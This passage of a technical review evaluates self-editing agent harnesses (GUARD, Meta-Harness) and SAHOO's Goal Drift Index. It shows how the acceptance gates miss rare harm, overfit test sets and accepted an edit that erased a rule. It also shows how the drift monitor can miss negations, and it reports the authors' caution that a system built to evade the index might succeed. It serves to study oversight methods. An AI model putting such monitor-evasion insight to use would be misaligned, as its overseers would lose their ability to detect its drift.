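With one shared harness instead of separate sections, GUARD still showed no forgetting, but its final accuracy was 72.35%, almost the same as GEPA's. Giving GEPA separate sections didn't help; it scored 71.55%.

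A larger ablation used 236 workplace tasks, with Gemini 3.8 Flash doing the work and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewing it. The full method scored 66.46%, compared with 65.81% for an agent with no edits. The score fell to 56.11% without the gate, and to 59.13% with a simpler ranking of failures and no protection for mastered rules. On these tasks, the gate helped mainly by blocking edits that would have made the agent worse than one with no edits.

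GUARD runs the test tasks once for each of the two candidates and again after any repair, and it also makes model calls to grade the checklists. After learning ends, the agent attempts each task only once. On a separate set of 43 calendar tasks, it used 54.5% fewer tokens per task than the unedited agent, not counting the tokens used during learning.

### Does the Goal Drift Index measure goals?

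A gate based on task scores can miss changes that don't affect those scores. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose monitoring such changes with a Goal Drift Index, which compares a model's current answer with its first one. It is a weighted sum of four measures:

| Component | Weight | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.38 | Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each answer's meaning |
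| Distributional | 0.29 | Collections of embeddings from the baseline and from recent answers |
| Structural | 0.21 | Length, number of lines, code blocks and lists |
| Lexical | 0.12 | How often each word appears |

People labelled a small set of answers as substantially drifted or not, and the researchers chose the four weights that best separated the two groups. They then set the threshold at 0.44, the value with the best F1 score, which balances missed drift against false alarms. One part of the paper describes calibration on six tasks and another on 18, and either number is small for setting four weights and a threshold.

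In the main test, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, attempted 189 tasks in programming, school mathematics and truthful question answering. It revised each answer up to 20 times, using feedback on quality and drift. Revision stopped early if the index passed its threshold, if quality levelled off or seemed likely to fall, or if an answer met none of its explicit constraints, such as valid program syntax or no invented facts.

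| Task | Quality, first → last | Mean index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 → 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 → 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 → 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Sahoo and colleagues expect that an unmonitored process would have done worse, but they did no run without the safeguards, so their experiment can't show that the safeguards reduced drift. They also report conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled before the limit, 27.5% and 91.5%.

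The index measures changes in text, which are only indirectly linked to goals. Adding "not" to "It is safe to restart the server now" reverses the advice, but the lexical component is only about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, which adds 0.007 to the index. A correct paraphrase that shares no words with the original adds the component's full 0.12. The semantic component might detect the reversal, but embeddings of a sentence and its negation are often similar. Even an unrelated embedding, at right angles to the first, adds only 0.19.

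Truthfulness tasks produced 91 fabrications, but their mean index was only 0.034 higher than for programming tasks and well below the threshold. The separate constraint checks detected the fabrications. The index would also rise if an agent kept the same goal but its answers became longer and better organised. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index measures departure from the first model's behaviour, so it can't show whether that behaviour was already bad. They also warn that a system designed to evade the index might succeed.

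### Where acceptance tests fail

Like the external checks used with language models, an acceptance test can miss whatever it doesn't sample. Meta-Harness's test included no tasks from earlier blocks, so it accepted the edit that erased the rule about asking. GUARD's test did include some, but no complete requests had arrived yet, so it accepted a rule that harmed performance on them.

Rare harm is hard to catch even among familiar tasks. If an edit breaks one task in 50, a random sample of 24 tasks has a 62% chance of including none of them. GUARD's 15-point tolerance can also hide harm. Breaking one requirement on a checklist of eight lowers the score by 12.5 points, so the gate doesn't count it as harm, however important that requirement is.

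A test that was once adequate can also go out of date. In the experiment with workplace tasks, GUARD rechecked the accepted harness whenever new training tasks arrived. One harness for human-resources tasks had passed earlier but failed the larger test, so the agent made a full reset to an empty harness.

Old tasks could cause the opposite problem, although neither group tested this. If users stopped sending incomplete requests, the stored ones could keep blocking improvements on complete requests. GUARD keeps a random sample of past tasks, so outdated ones would disappear only gradually. Deleting them sooner would help the agent adapt, but would leave the old skill unprotected if those requests returned.

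Repeated selection can overfit any fixed set of tasks. If a useless edit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, an agent that tries 20 independent useless edits has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Meta-Harness's results are consistent with this. In the topic stream, it kept only edits that improved accuracy on its test tasks, but after the first block its accuracy on separate tasks was 4.5 points lower than at the start.

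Zhang and colleagues derive a margin of error that grows with the number of versions tested. For four versions, 24 tasks and scores that typically vary by 25 points, their formula gives a margin of more than 30 points at 95% confidence. They acknowledge that they can't use the formula to certify gains at their sample sizes.

Developers can also overfit a test. GUARD's headline accuracy of 80.80% on the calendar tasks came from the last and best of five configurations that its developers tried on the same 43 test tasks. The five averaged 77.09%, which is probably a fairer estimate, though all of them beat the best competing method's 74.52%.

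Lucky scores can also stop an agent from learning. On a fixed set of tasks, GUARD stores an accepted harness's score and doesn't rerun the harness. If that score was too high by chance, every later edit has to beat the inflated score. Rerunning the current harness alongside each candidate would correct this, but would take about 50% more runs when there are two candidates.
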